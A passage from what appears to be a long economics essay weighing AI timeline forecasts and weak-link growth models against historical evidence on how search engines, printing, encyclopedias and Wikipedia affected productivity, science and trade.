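The dates agree quite well, but they are not four independent confirmations because much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. The dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3 times.

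The group's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for a less demanding milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no further change. Even the most aggressive version of their model then put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. People should change their minds when they are surprised, but a forecast that moves this far on one heavily redacted report could move back just as quickly. Elsewhere, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many others remain sceptical.

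These forecasts are about when AI capabilities will be invented, not when people will use them intensively or when GDP might change.

### How growth could explode

Some economic models do connect such an invention to growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the discovery of ideas. Today a richer economy can buy more machines but cannot quickly produce more scientists. Once machines do the research, higher output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output again.

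A simplified version shows how fast this becomes. Let the growth rate start at 2% a year and rise in proportion to output:

growth rate = 2% × (output ÷ today's output)

Output first doubles after 25 years. Growth is then 4%, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, the one after that takes 6.25, and so on. These times add up to 50 years, when output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result means only that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. Growth in the model eventually exceeds the 15% a year in Korinek and colleagues' fastest scenario.

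### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, think growth will be held back for a long time. Jones points out that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period. Jones's explanation, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

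Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and a lot of one task cannot easily make up for a lack of another. Economists measure how easily it can with the elasticity of substitution, which Jones and Tonetti set below one. At an elasticity of one half, the formula is:

output = 1 ÷ (sum of each task's share ÷ that task's output)

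Every task starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. The table shows what happens when AI improves some tasks and the output of the others stays the same.

| Share of tasks that AI improves | Total output if AI does them 10 times as well | Total output if AI does unlimited amounts of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If software makes up 2% of all tasks, unlimited free software makes the economy only 2% richer. The really large numbers appear when hardly any tasks are left for people. (The table is a little too pessimistic, because people whose tasks AI took over could move to the remaining ones and raise their output too.)

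Jones and Tonetti broke down American growth since 1950 by source to see how automation has contributed so far. They find that firms gain nothing at the moment they switch a task from people to machines, because they switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in private business up to 2023 would not have happened.

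This history is partly good news for AI optimists. If it holds for AI, the saving from automating a task may start small and grow every year as the models improve. Acemoglu's formula misses this growth because it uses a fixed saving. But the history is rather uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they themselves call heroic.

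They then used the model to project future growth. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth speeds up for decades, so the weak links delay the acceleration but don't prevent it.

The results are very sensitive to the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier version of the paper, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario discussed in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). But Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by then, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones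 assumes.

The weak-links argument is a good reply to the claim that superhuman programmers will make the economy ten times larger, but it is less reassuring if AI does all white-collar work. If that work is half of all tasks, output can at most double under the table's simple assumptions. Doubling over ten years would still mean growth of 7% a year, which the American economy has reached in single peacetime years but never sustained for a peacetime decade. The dispute is therefore mostly about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, many of which require manual work or a person whom others trust.

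### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

Scientists already face a weak link of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before publishing the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent for research. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own hypothesis first.

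The AI's list took two days, but Penadés could recognise the right answer on it only because the team had already spent years doing the experiments. A laboratory starting from the same list would have had five untested ideas. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing.

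A laboratory can make more discoveries even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose it can test ten ideas a year and two turn out to be right. If AI supplies a hundred ideas and ranks them well enough that four of the ten tested are right, the laboratory doubles its discoveries with the same number of experiments, leaving ninety ideas untested. Whether this is happening depends on how good the rankings are, which scientists' reports of hours saved do not measure.

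### Forecasts that the next few years will test

This view's predictions are the boldest of the four and have the earliest dates. If the AI Futures Project is right, by the end of 2027 at least one company will have AI researchers that it values more than the best human ones. Outsiders could partly check this by looking at whether AI companies are still competing to hire people.

The economic effects should follow soon afterwards. If agents halved the cost of a tenth of what the economy produces, output would rise by about 5%. Spread over three years, that would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth, more than the acceleration of 1995 to 2004. Supporters of this view should expect to see a rise of that size by about 2030, and growth well outside the historical range by 2040. The rise should begin in work that people do entirely on computers. Firms that only buy agents should gain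 almost as much as firms that reorganise, contrary to what the productivity J-curve implies.

The technical forecast could come true while the economic one fails. If agents can reliably do a week's work by 2030, but software and accounting firms produce no more per hour than they did in 2026, Jones and Tonetti will have been right about the weak links. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would be a fair reason for the forecasters to miss their dates. Other people could check whether it had happened, so it would be harder to abuse as an excuse than the claim that firms have not finished reorganising.

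## What search engines changed in knowledge work, and what that was worth

All four views depend partly on how much search engines helped people at work, which few researchers have tried to measure. Two well-known estimates, one by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, and one by the consulting firm McKinsey, draw on an experiment at the University of Michigan. Participants looked for answers to the same questions, some on the web and others in a library.

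### The library against the web

Chen, Jeon and Kim (2010), in *A Day without a Search Engine*, drew their questions from a random sample of 2,515 queries that Americans had typed into a major search engine in May 2009. Removing duplicates left 600 queries, and dropping those that made sense only on the web, such as searches for a particular website or a file to download, left 356. Students trained in online searching turned these into full questions. The researchers then discarded some, such as requests for cheat codes for computer games, and used 25 for trial runs, which left 305.

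Half of the 244 participants searched, while the other half each followed a searcher and logged the searcher's actions and how long they took. Each searcher got five questions, and each question went to one person on the web and another in the university library. Library searchers could use the catalogue and shelves, and could consult a librarian on two questions. Searchers earned up to $4 per question, half of it for the quality of the answer.

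| | Web | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99.7% | 90.2% |
| Average time, for questions answered in both places | 7 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Sources looked at per question | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Sources used in the answer | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Library science students then rated the sources. They judged the library sources more trustworthy and authoritative, and the web sources more relevant and more likely to contain enough information. They saw no clear difference in overall quality. People who had used the web found the work less tiring and were more confident that their answers were right.

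These questions came from people who had chosen to use a search engine, which may have favoured the web. The published version, *A day without a search engine* (2014), therefore adds questions that people had sent to librarians at the Internet Public Library. These took 9 minutes to answer on the web and 19 in the library, a saving of 10 minutes, compared with 15 for the search-engine questions. For the added questions, the raters preferred the library's sources overall.

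Chen and colleagues also report that web searchers got 66% of factual questions right, against 43% in the library. If these questions took the average time for search-engine questions, each correct answer took about 11 minutes on the web and 51 in the library, a saving of 40 minutes. Frey is right that a search engine doesn't make up sources, but web searchers still got a third of the factual questions wrong, so people could evidently get wrong answers from real sources.

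The 22 minutes excludes the journey to the library, because timing began once people were inside. It also excludes the time of the librarians, whom 70% of the library searchers asked for help, and the time people spent on questions they never managed to answer. But before the web, most office workers who needed a fact used a shelf of reference books or asked a colleague instead of going to a university library, and many of their questions probably took much less than 22 minutes.

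### Half a question a day

Varian used the 15 minutes to estimate the monetary value of search. Multiplying 15 minutes by the number of questions people now ask would give too high a figure, because people ask more questions when answers are easier to get. For example, hardly anyone would have gone to a library to find out who played the villain in an old film.

Suppose a worker asks half a question a day when an answer takes 7 minutes, and none when it takes 22. Some of the new questions were almost worth 22 minutes, so being able to ask them for 7 is a gain of nearly 15. Others are barely worth 7 minutes, and the worker gains almost nothing from asking them. If the questions are spread evenly between these extremes, the average gain is half of 15 minutes:

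gain per day = ½ × 15 minutes × ½ question = 3.75 minutes

This gain is the area of a triangle on a graph of the number of questions against the minutes each one takes. At $22 an hour, it is worth about $1.37 a day, or $500 a year, which is $65 billion a year for 130 million workers. The $500 is close to the $564 implied by how people ranked losing search against other losses, but only about 3% of the $17,530 they wanted for giving it up.

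A reasonable guess is that the average American internet user looked up about half a work question a day in 2010. *The impact of Internet technologies*, a McKinsey report (Bughin, Corb and colleagues, 2011), estimated that this user made about 1,500 searches that year and found that 38% of searches worldwide were for work. The web searchers in Michigan typed about three queries per question. Together these figures give the estimate of half a question a day, or somewhat less after removing searches made only to reach a website.

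Varian's 3.75-minute gain measures how much the answers are worth beyond the time spent finding them, rather than time saved. A worker who used to ask nothing and now asks half a question a day spends 3.5 minutes a day more on searching. The gain raises output only if the answers help the worker do the job better, and much of it has nothing to do with work. The calculation also covers all 365 days of the year. Counting only 250 working days would reduce the total to $45 billion.

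### Why national statistics would miss it

3.75 minutes is just under 0.8% of an eight-hour day. Suppose, generously, that the whole gain falls in working time and raises output by the same percentage. If search took ten years to spread, it would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is about as much as Acemoglu expects from AI, and too little to distinguish from the usual fluctuations.

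The result depends on a few assumptions that are easy to change:

| Assumption | Gain per day | Value per year | Extra growth over ten years, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varian's calculation | 3.75 minutes | $65 billion | 0.08 |
| Search saves 10 minutes, as with the librarians' questions | 2.5 minutes | $43 billion | 0.05 |
| People would have asked just as many questions without search | 7.5 minutes | $130 billion | 0.16 |
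| Every library answer also needs a 30-minute trip | 11.25 minutes | $196 billion | 0.23 |

The last row is probably too generous, since people can answer several questions in one trip. Even so, its 0.23 points would be less than a quarter of the acceleration between 1995 and 2004. If the true figure is near Varian's, productivity growth would have looked much the same with or without search engines. The slowdown after 2004 is therefore very weak evidence about whether they were useful.

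Sixty-five billion dollars a year is a large benefit from a service that is free to use, even though it is too small next to a $15 trillion economy to show up in growth figures.

### McKinsey's $780 billion

Bughin and colleagues produced much larger estimates, with search creating $780 billion of gross value worldwide in 2009, or about 50 cents per search. Of that, they estimated that $540 billion was part of GDP. For the United States, they estimated a gross value of $242 billion, and the part included in GDP equaled 1.2% of the economy.

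Most of this value has little to do with finding information faster at work. For example, American retailers' sales account for $57 to $67 billion of it. Bughin and colleagues acknowledge that some of those purchases would have happened without search, and that many of the benefits came at the expense of other companies. If a florist near the top of the search results wins a customer from one further down, the gross value includes the first florist's gain but doesn't subtract the second's loss.

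For knowledge workers at American firms, the estimate is $49 to $73 billion. The arithmetic is simple enough to check:

- Knowledge workers spend five hours a week searching for information, about 12% of their time.
- Search technology makes them 10 to 15% more productive during those hours, which saves 26 to 39 hours a year.
- At an average wage of $34.10 an hour, that is worth roughly $890 to $1,330 per worker.
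- There are 55 million such workers.

The second step determines the result, and it is an assumption. Bughin and colleagues cite three sources for their range of 10 to 15%, which they call conservative, but they don't explain how they derived it from those sources. In one of the three, the Michigan experiment, searchers needed 68% less time on the web than in the library.

A gain of 10 to 15% on 12% of working time is 1.2 to 1.8% of a knowledge worker's week. Since these workers make up a little over 40% of the workforce, that is 0.5 to 0.8% of all working time, almost the same as Varian's result. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the two estimates describe very different workers. Varian's spends about 25 minutes a week searching and gains a lot relative to that time, while McKinsey's spends five hours and gains relatively little.

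Combining McKinsey's hours with the Michigan times gives a much higher estimate. At 7 minutes each, a knowledge worker could look up the answers to about 43 questions in five hours. By Varian's method, the gain would then be more than five hours a week, or about 5% of all working time across the economy. Spread over ten years, that would add half a percentage point a year to growth, which would be easy to notice. A gain that large is hard to believe, because much of those five hours probably goes on looking for a firm's own contracts, emails and spreadsheets, which a web search engine can't find. But nobody seems to have measured how the five hours divide up, so the low estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests.

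Even the figure of 1.2% of American GDP implies only a modest effect on growth. If all of it was new output that built up from 1995, when AltaVista launched, to 2009, search added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

### Google's part in the research

Google was involved in all three studies. A Google Research Award and a National Science Foundation grant helped pay for the Michigan experiment, and Chen and colleagues thank Varian for helpful discussions. Varian made the second estimate while working for Google. Bughin and colleagues describe their report as independent, but it uses research conducted with Google, and Varian reviewed it. Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose research on productivity appears in earlier sections, also reviewed it.

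The results could still be right. Chen and colleagues explain their method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and their finding that the web is faster than a library is plausible. Google had every reason to want a large number, so a result below 1% of the working day is more believable than a huge one would have been.

A more recent estimate is lower still. Google's *Opening up opportunities in the UK* reports that search engines save British adults the equivalent of one extra bank holiday a year, according to the research firm Public First. If that means an eight-hour day, the saving is about 80 seconds a day, compared with Varian's 3.75 minutes.

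### Teachers, doctors and librarians

An average of a few minutes a day can hide large changes in some jobs. Bughin and colleagues cite a survey of biology teachers in New York State in which 99% used search engines to plan their teaching, while only 20% used digital libraries. In another survey, 86% of American doctors searched online for medical information, and a third of their searches changed how they treated patients.

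If the doctors' answers are accurate, search matters in medicine mainly because it changes how doctors treat patients, and the time it saves is a minor benefit. But Google helped to run that survey too, and the 411 doctors were reporting on themselves. The survey also doesn't show whether their patients did any better. Any improvement in patients' health would mostly be missing from productivity figures, because statisticians struggle to measure the quality of care.

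Search engines took over part of librarians' work. Most of the library searchers in Michigan needed a librarian's help, while the web searchers managed alone and were faster. Quick factual questions are the part of reference work that librarians can lose most easily. People still sent librarians the questions on which the library had better sources, which suggests that librarians kept an advantage on harder or less common requests.

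Search also created work for new go-betweens. Bughin and colleagues describe Justdial, an Indian company whose operators took about 250,000 phone calls a day and searched the web for people who had no internet access or couldn't read. Smaller firms could also reach distant customers. Shoes of Prey, an Australian company that let customers design their own shoes, made about 40% of its sales abroad after advertising through search. Counting the minutes saved per question misses this kind of gain, because before search such a company would have struggled to find enough customers to exist.

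### Scientists and the first page of results

Scientists are a useful group to study because their citations record which earlier work they drew on. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, Evans (2008) combined citations from 1945 to 2005, drawn from a database of 34 million articles, with information on when journals went online. Evans found that as more back issues came online, scientists cited newer articles, and their citations went to fewer journals and articles, even though they had more to choose from.

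Evans's explanation is that searching is more efficient than browsing. A chemist leafing through a printed volume for one article passes dozens of others, some of them useful, while one who searches goes straight to the article and then follows links to what others are citing. Researchers who search therefore reach the prevailing opinion sooner, which may help a field agree faster but leave it with fewer ideas to build on. In the University of Chicago's press release, *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), Evans compares new findings to films that cinemas drop after a poor first weekend.

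This is compatible with the Michigan experiment, where people on the web looked at more sources than people in the library. Ten chemists who each read three articles from different shelves may read thirty different articles between them, but only four if they each read the same four from the first page of search results. Open Access News (2008) compares Evans's result with a study in which better access greatly increased the number of articles that researchers requested, and suggests that they may be viewing more articles while citing fewer.

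Citing fewer articles could be a good sign if search helps scientists find the best work and ignore the rest. We can't tell from citation counts whether that is happening, or whether scientists are missing good ideas because everyone reads the same things. Evans also didn't measure how many discoveries scientists made, so his result doesn't show that science slowed down. But it is a reason to doubt that science speeds up as much as access to research does.

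### Remembering less

In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published four experiments in *Science* on what became known as the Google effect. In some of them, people typed in trivia, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who expected to be able to find the information again remembered less of it, but were better at remembering where it was. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, points out that nobody in these experiments used a search engine. The participants believed they had saved the facts in a computer file.

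Another of the four experiments found that after hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google" and "Yahoo", as if the questions had made them think of the internet. A large replication project repeated the experiment with 234 people and found no clear effect. According to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, part of an online record of replications, a difference at least as large as the one in the replication would arise by chance 45% of the time.

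Sparrow objected that the new version differed from the original in important ways, such as showing each word several times and using outdated computer terms from 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the experiment with new words, each shown once, to address these criticisms. The results from 89 people were five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

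The finding that people remember saved information less well than deleted information looks more reliable. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, replicated it, but only when people thought the computer could be trusted to save the information. In more recent experiments, reported in *Digital amnesia*, people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them much less well than people who only looked at them.

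*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. That average is hard to interpret because the studies measured things as different as recall, brain activity and confidence in one's own memory. Individual results ranged from an implausibly large effect to a large one in the opposite direction.

For an office worker, forgetting things that are easy to find again may be sensible, and it usually wastes little time. A fact that takes 7 minutes to find online has to be looked up four times before the searches take longer than one 22-minute search in a library, and people who remember where they found it will be faster the second time. Forgetting does more harm when someone needs the knowledge to know what to ask. A doctor who has forgotten that two drugs interact badly can look it up in a few minutes, but only if something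 makes the doctor suspect a problem.

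## What printed and online encyclopedias did for growth, science and trade

Search engines reached most people in rich countries within a few years, so economists have hardly any non-users to compare with users. Printing spread much more slowly, which lets them compare cities that had printers with cities that didn't. Johannes Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 books cost about a third of what they used to, but printers had set up in only 205 of 1,811 European cities.

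### Cities with a printing press

In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) asked whether cities that had a press by 1500 grew faster over the next century. Nobody has income figures for most of these cities, so he measured growth by population. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, usually with better pay and prospects.

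| Comparison | Extra population by 1600 with an early press | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All cities, allowing for size, location and institutions | 21% | 7 to 36% |
| The same question, using distance from Mainz | 78% | 1 to 215% |
| Ports only | 301% | 76 to 814% |
| Cities without a port | 11% | −18 to 48% |

Printers may have chosen cities that were about to flourish, which could also explain the first row. But the same cities had grown no faster than others between 1400 and 1500. Dittmar's main argument is that a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press, whatever its prospects, because few people knew how to make durable metal type. It needed a precise mix of lead, tin and antimony, which was a trade secret, and the first known printed instructions for making it date from 1540. Most early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle in Mainz.

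If being near Mainz helped a city only by bringing it a press, then comparing near and far cities shows how presses affected growth. Cities closer to Mainz grew faster after 1500, but not before. Dittmar also tested distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant result for any of them.

This method gives a much larger effect than the simple comparison, which is odd. If printers had picked the most promising cities, correcting for that should have made the effect smaller. Dittmar suggests that owning a press is a crude measure of a city's whole print culture, which was probably richer near Mainz. That may be right, but the range of 1 to 215% is so wide that the method is much better evidence that printing helped cities grow than of how much it helped.

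The difference between ports and other cities suggests how printing helped. From the 1480s, presses turned out textbooks of commercial arithmetic, which taught students to convert currencies and divide profits. Merchants' manuals explained double-entry bookkeeping, and some had tables for working out interest, tariffs and transport costs. These were reference tools, and merchants in ports had the most use for them. (Only 16 ports with an early press are in this comparison, so the 301% is very rough.)

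The benefits stayed local partly because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Transporting and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

Presses also printed religious propaganda and helped spread the Reformation, and the wars that followed emptied many German and Dutch cities. In an unadjusted comparison, cities with presses had grown about 20 percentage points more than cities without them by 1600, but only 7 points more by 1800. Dittmar thinks religious conflict may have cancelled some of the economic gains from printing.

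### Subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*

Diderot and d'Alembert's encyclopedia began as a luxury. An edition of 1777–79 cost a fifth as much as the original, but that was still about 26 weeks' wages for a carpenter. One of that edition's publishers secretly kept a list of sales, which Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used in *Human Capital and Industrialization* to count subscribers in 193 French cities.

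Between 1750 and 1850, as France industrialised, cities with subscribers grew by about 67% and those without by about 30%. Large cities were more likely to have at least one subscriber, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also compared cities of similar size in the same area. Those with subscribers still grew 16 to 28% more. Between 1700 and 1750 the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

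Departments with higher literacy, measured by the share of men who could sign their marriage certificate, were richer to begin with but did not grow faster. A city's purchases of books in general did not predict its growth either.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer use subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* to find places with many scientifically minded merchants, officials and manufacturers, and do not argue that the book itself caused growth. These people were there long before the books arrived. Cities that had a scientific society before 1750 had almost four times as many subscribers per person as other cities. Such people could read about a British machine, understand how it worked and hire someone to build it. A survey of more than 14,000 French firms in the 1840s supports this explanation. Firms in areas with many subscribers were more productive in industries where technology was changing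 quickly, but not in traditional ones.

The main doubt is whether knowledge caused the growth or only accompanied something else that did. Subscribers needed money, for example, and local wealth could also have paid for factories. Squicciarini and Voigtländer reply that places with more noble families, a rough sign of local wealth, grew faster only if they also had many subscribers. But they accept that deeper causes, such as local culture, could explain both the subscriptions and the growth.

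So the study provides very little evidence of how much an encyclopedia adds to growth. It is better evidence that technical knowledge has economic benefits where some people know enough to act on it, and that these people may be a small minority. Professionals, merchants and manufacturers made up only 17% of the 137 subscribers on a surviving list from Besançon.

### Technical books in Japanese

In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could have found 71 technical books. Japanese readers were not much better off, and books were hard to translate for them because Japanese had no words for many of the new machines and processes.

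The Japanese government paid for technical dictionaries and then for translations, and 74% of the translators were its own employees. Japan's national library had 706 technical books in Japanese published by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890. By then, only English and French had more technical books. Manufactured goods rose from about 20% of Japan's exports in 1883 to about 60% in 1896.

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, tested whether the books contributed to the exports. They expected translated knowledge to help some industries more than others. To estimate how much each industry stood to gain, they compared the wording of its English technical manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Manuals on spinning yarn shared a lot of vocabulary with the patents, while those on charcoal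 shared very little, so a Japanese spinner had much more to learn from British technology than a charcoal burner did.

Between the early 1880s and the years just before 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure. Productivity in those industries grew 1.2 points a year faster, which adds up to a gap of about 35% over 25 years.

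The timing supports the idea that the translations caused the growth. From 1875 to 1880, the Japanese industries with the most to learn from Britain had slower export growth than the rest, as in most poor countries. The pattern reversed only around 1890, after the translations but more than thirty years after Japan opened to foreign trade. Evidence from other regions is consistent with this, since places that spoke one of the four main technical languages did better in these industries than places that did not.

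Still, this evidence comes only from Japan, where much else was changing in the 1880s. The Osaka Spinning Company opened a large steam-powered cotton mill in 1883, and its profits attracted imitators. Juhász and colleagues show that the effect remains when they leave out textiles or account for how much steam power each industry used. The effect of the books is harder to separate from that of teachers. The government also hired British instructors for its engineering colleges, and a translated manual is probably much more useful to someone who has had a good teacher.

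### How Britannica lost its market

The commercial history of encyclopedias suggests that sales are a poor measure of a tool's value. In 1990 Encyclopædia Britannica had revenue of about $650 million and sold 120,000 sets in the United States, many of them door to door. A set cost well over $1,000. In 1996 it sold about 40,000 sets, and the financier Jacob Safra bought the company for a reported $135 million.

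Microsoft's Encarta caused much of the fall in Britannica's sales. It first cost $395, but the price soon fell to $99, and many new computers came with a free copy. Microsoft had licensed most of the text from Funk & Wagnalls, an encyclopedia sold in American supermarkets, and scholars would have preferred Britannica's. But parents who had once bought Britannica to help their children at school could now buy a computer instead and get an encyclopedia with it.

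Wikipedia then drew customers away from Encarta, as Encarta had from Britannica. Britannica printed 12,000 sets of its last print edition, dated 2010, and had sold about 8,000 when it announced in 2012 that it would stop printing. By then print brought in less than 1% of its revenue, and the company survived by selling teaching materials and online subscriptions.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, had revenue of about $185 million in its 2023–24 financial year, mostly from donations. That is less than a third of Britannica's 1990 revenue, even before allowing for inflation, yet Wikipedia reaches far more people. The benefit now goes to readers as consumer surplus. Britannica's lost sales hardly showed up in national statistics, because its 1990 revenue was only about 0.01% of American GDP.

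### Four errors against three

Being cheaper would not have made Wikipedia better if it had been full of mistakes. In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Britannica to experts without telling them which was which. In 42 usable reviews, the experts found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia's articles.

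In 2006 Britannica published a reply calling the study "fatally flawed" and asking *Nature* to retract it. It complained that *Nature* had sent reviewers extracts instead of whole articles. One reviewer had criticised omissions after seeing only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Some of the text came from a yearbook or a children's edition. *Nature* had also not checked whether the reviewers' corrections were correct. *Nature* refused to retract the study, saying it had treated both encyclopedias the same way.

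Britannica was right that the counts were unreliable. Even on *Nature*'s figures, Wikipedia had about a third more errors, but it was surprising that unpaid volunteers came so close. Their encyclopedia was also far larger. Thompson and Hanley's *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* puts the English edition at 1.8 billion words in 2017, against 40 million for Britannica. For most of Wikipedia's topics, readers had no other encyclopedia article to turn to.

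Professionals came to rely on Wikipedia. In a 2009 study that Thompson and Hanley cite, 70% of junior doctors had looked up medical information on it in a given week, and they used it for 26% of their cases.

### Adding articles at random

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with a printed encyclopedia. Thompson and Hanley wanted to know whether scientists use Wikipedia in their research, but couldn't tell from citations, because only about 0.01% of scientific papers cite it and universities tell people not to.

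Researchers paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. In January 2015, they posted a random half and withheld the rest (Zastrow, 2017). They then searched the full text of Elsevier's journals for papers with similar wording. If chemists had simply become more interested in these topics, the withheld articles would have matched later papers as well as the posted ones did.

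Later scientific papers moved closer to the wording of the posted Wikipedia articles. Thompson and Hanley estimate that an average new article was read tens of thousands of times and changed the text of hundreds of related papers. The effect was strongest in the richest quarter of countries. Papers cited in the new articles also gained citations, so some scientists seem to have used Wikipedia to decide what to read next. Review articles in journals have a similar effect, though a single Wikipedia article's effect is weaker.

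Picking up an article's wording is not the same as making a discovery, and 43 articles in one science is a small sample. Evans found that scientists with online access cited a narrower range of work, and an encyclopedia article could narrow that range further by steering everyone to the same few references.

*Wikipedia Matters* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether better Wikipedia pages attract tourists. The researchers chose 60 Spanish cities whose pages were fairly short in Dutch, French, German and Italian. In August 2014, they expanded each city's pages in two of those languages, picked at random, adding a photograph and about two paragraphs of text, mostly translated from the Spanish page. Spanish hotels record where their guests live, so the researchers could see whether a city with a better German page, for example, attracted more visitors from Germany.

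Dutch editors deleted every addition within a day, and the main results exclude that language. In the other languages, 93% of the new text was still there about four months later. The longer pages raised hotel stays by about 9% in the tourist season. The increase was about 33% where the original page was very short, and there was no increase where it was already well developed.

A 9% increase would be a remarkably large effect for two paragraphs. If Germans normally spend 1,000 nights a month in a city's hotels, it means 90 more nights. Foreign visitors to Spain spend an average of 101 euros a day, so the city would take in about 9,000 euros more a month. It is odd that more cities had not already improved their own pages, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact size of the effect. Still, the random design makes it hard to dispute that the text had some effect.

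### Why a local gain can vanish in national figures

Suppose two Spanish cities each have 1,000 German hotel nights a month, and one gets a better Wikipedia page. If 43 nights move to it from the other city, it has 1,043 and the other has 957. The first city is 9% ahead, but Spain's total hasn't changed. Hinnosaar and colleagues say they cannot distinguish new visitors from diverted ones in their experiment. Some of the nights were probably diverted, so the gain to Spain is probably smaller than 9%, possibly much smaller.

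The same problem affects studies of city growth. When a weaver leaves a city without a press for one with a press, the gap between their populations widens by two, but the country has no more weavers. Dittmar assumes that presses did not hold back growth in other cities, and gives some evidence for this. Even if cities with presses grew partly by drawing people from other cities, those people may have produced more after they moved.

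The productivity measure for Japan removes any change common to all industries. The 1.2 points therefore show how far some industries pulled ahead of others, but not how much faster the whole economy grew.

Real gains can also be too small to show up in national totals, as with early steam power. Economists found no clear effect of printing on national income or productivity. If cities with presses produced a tenth of a country's output and printing made them 20% more productive over a century, national growth would rise by only 0.02 percentage points a year, too little to detect in any surviving records.

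Local comparisons will also show no effect if a tool reaches every city at once and helps them all equally, even when the country gains a great deal. This is roughly the situation with web search and free chatbots. Printing is easier to study because books were so expensive to move.

### Fewer questions and fewer visitors

The experiments also show why Wikipedia's contributors matter. Much of the information in language models comes from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. If people ask chatbots instead, fewer will visit these sites, and fewer may contribute.

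This has clearly happened on Stack Overflow. A 2024 paper by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimates that activity there fell by 25% relative to comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The comparison sites were similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where its early versions were less useful. The declines were similar among experienced and inexperienced users, and the quality of posts didn't clearly change, so the site was losing more than beginners' repeated questions.

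The number of questions continued to fall. Programmers posted about 200,000 a month at the peak in 2014 and only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. AI did not cause all of this decline. The number had been falling for years before ChatGPT, and many users complained that moderators were unfriendly to newcomers.

Wikipedia has lost much less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that, after it improved its filtering of automated visits, human visits were down about 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed AI answers and social media but, unlike the Stack Overflow study, had no comparison group. A study by Liang Lyu, Daron Acemoglu and others compared Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers with articles that did not. Among newly created, popular articles, views and edits fell more for the similar ones.

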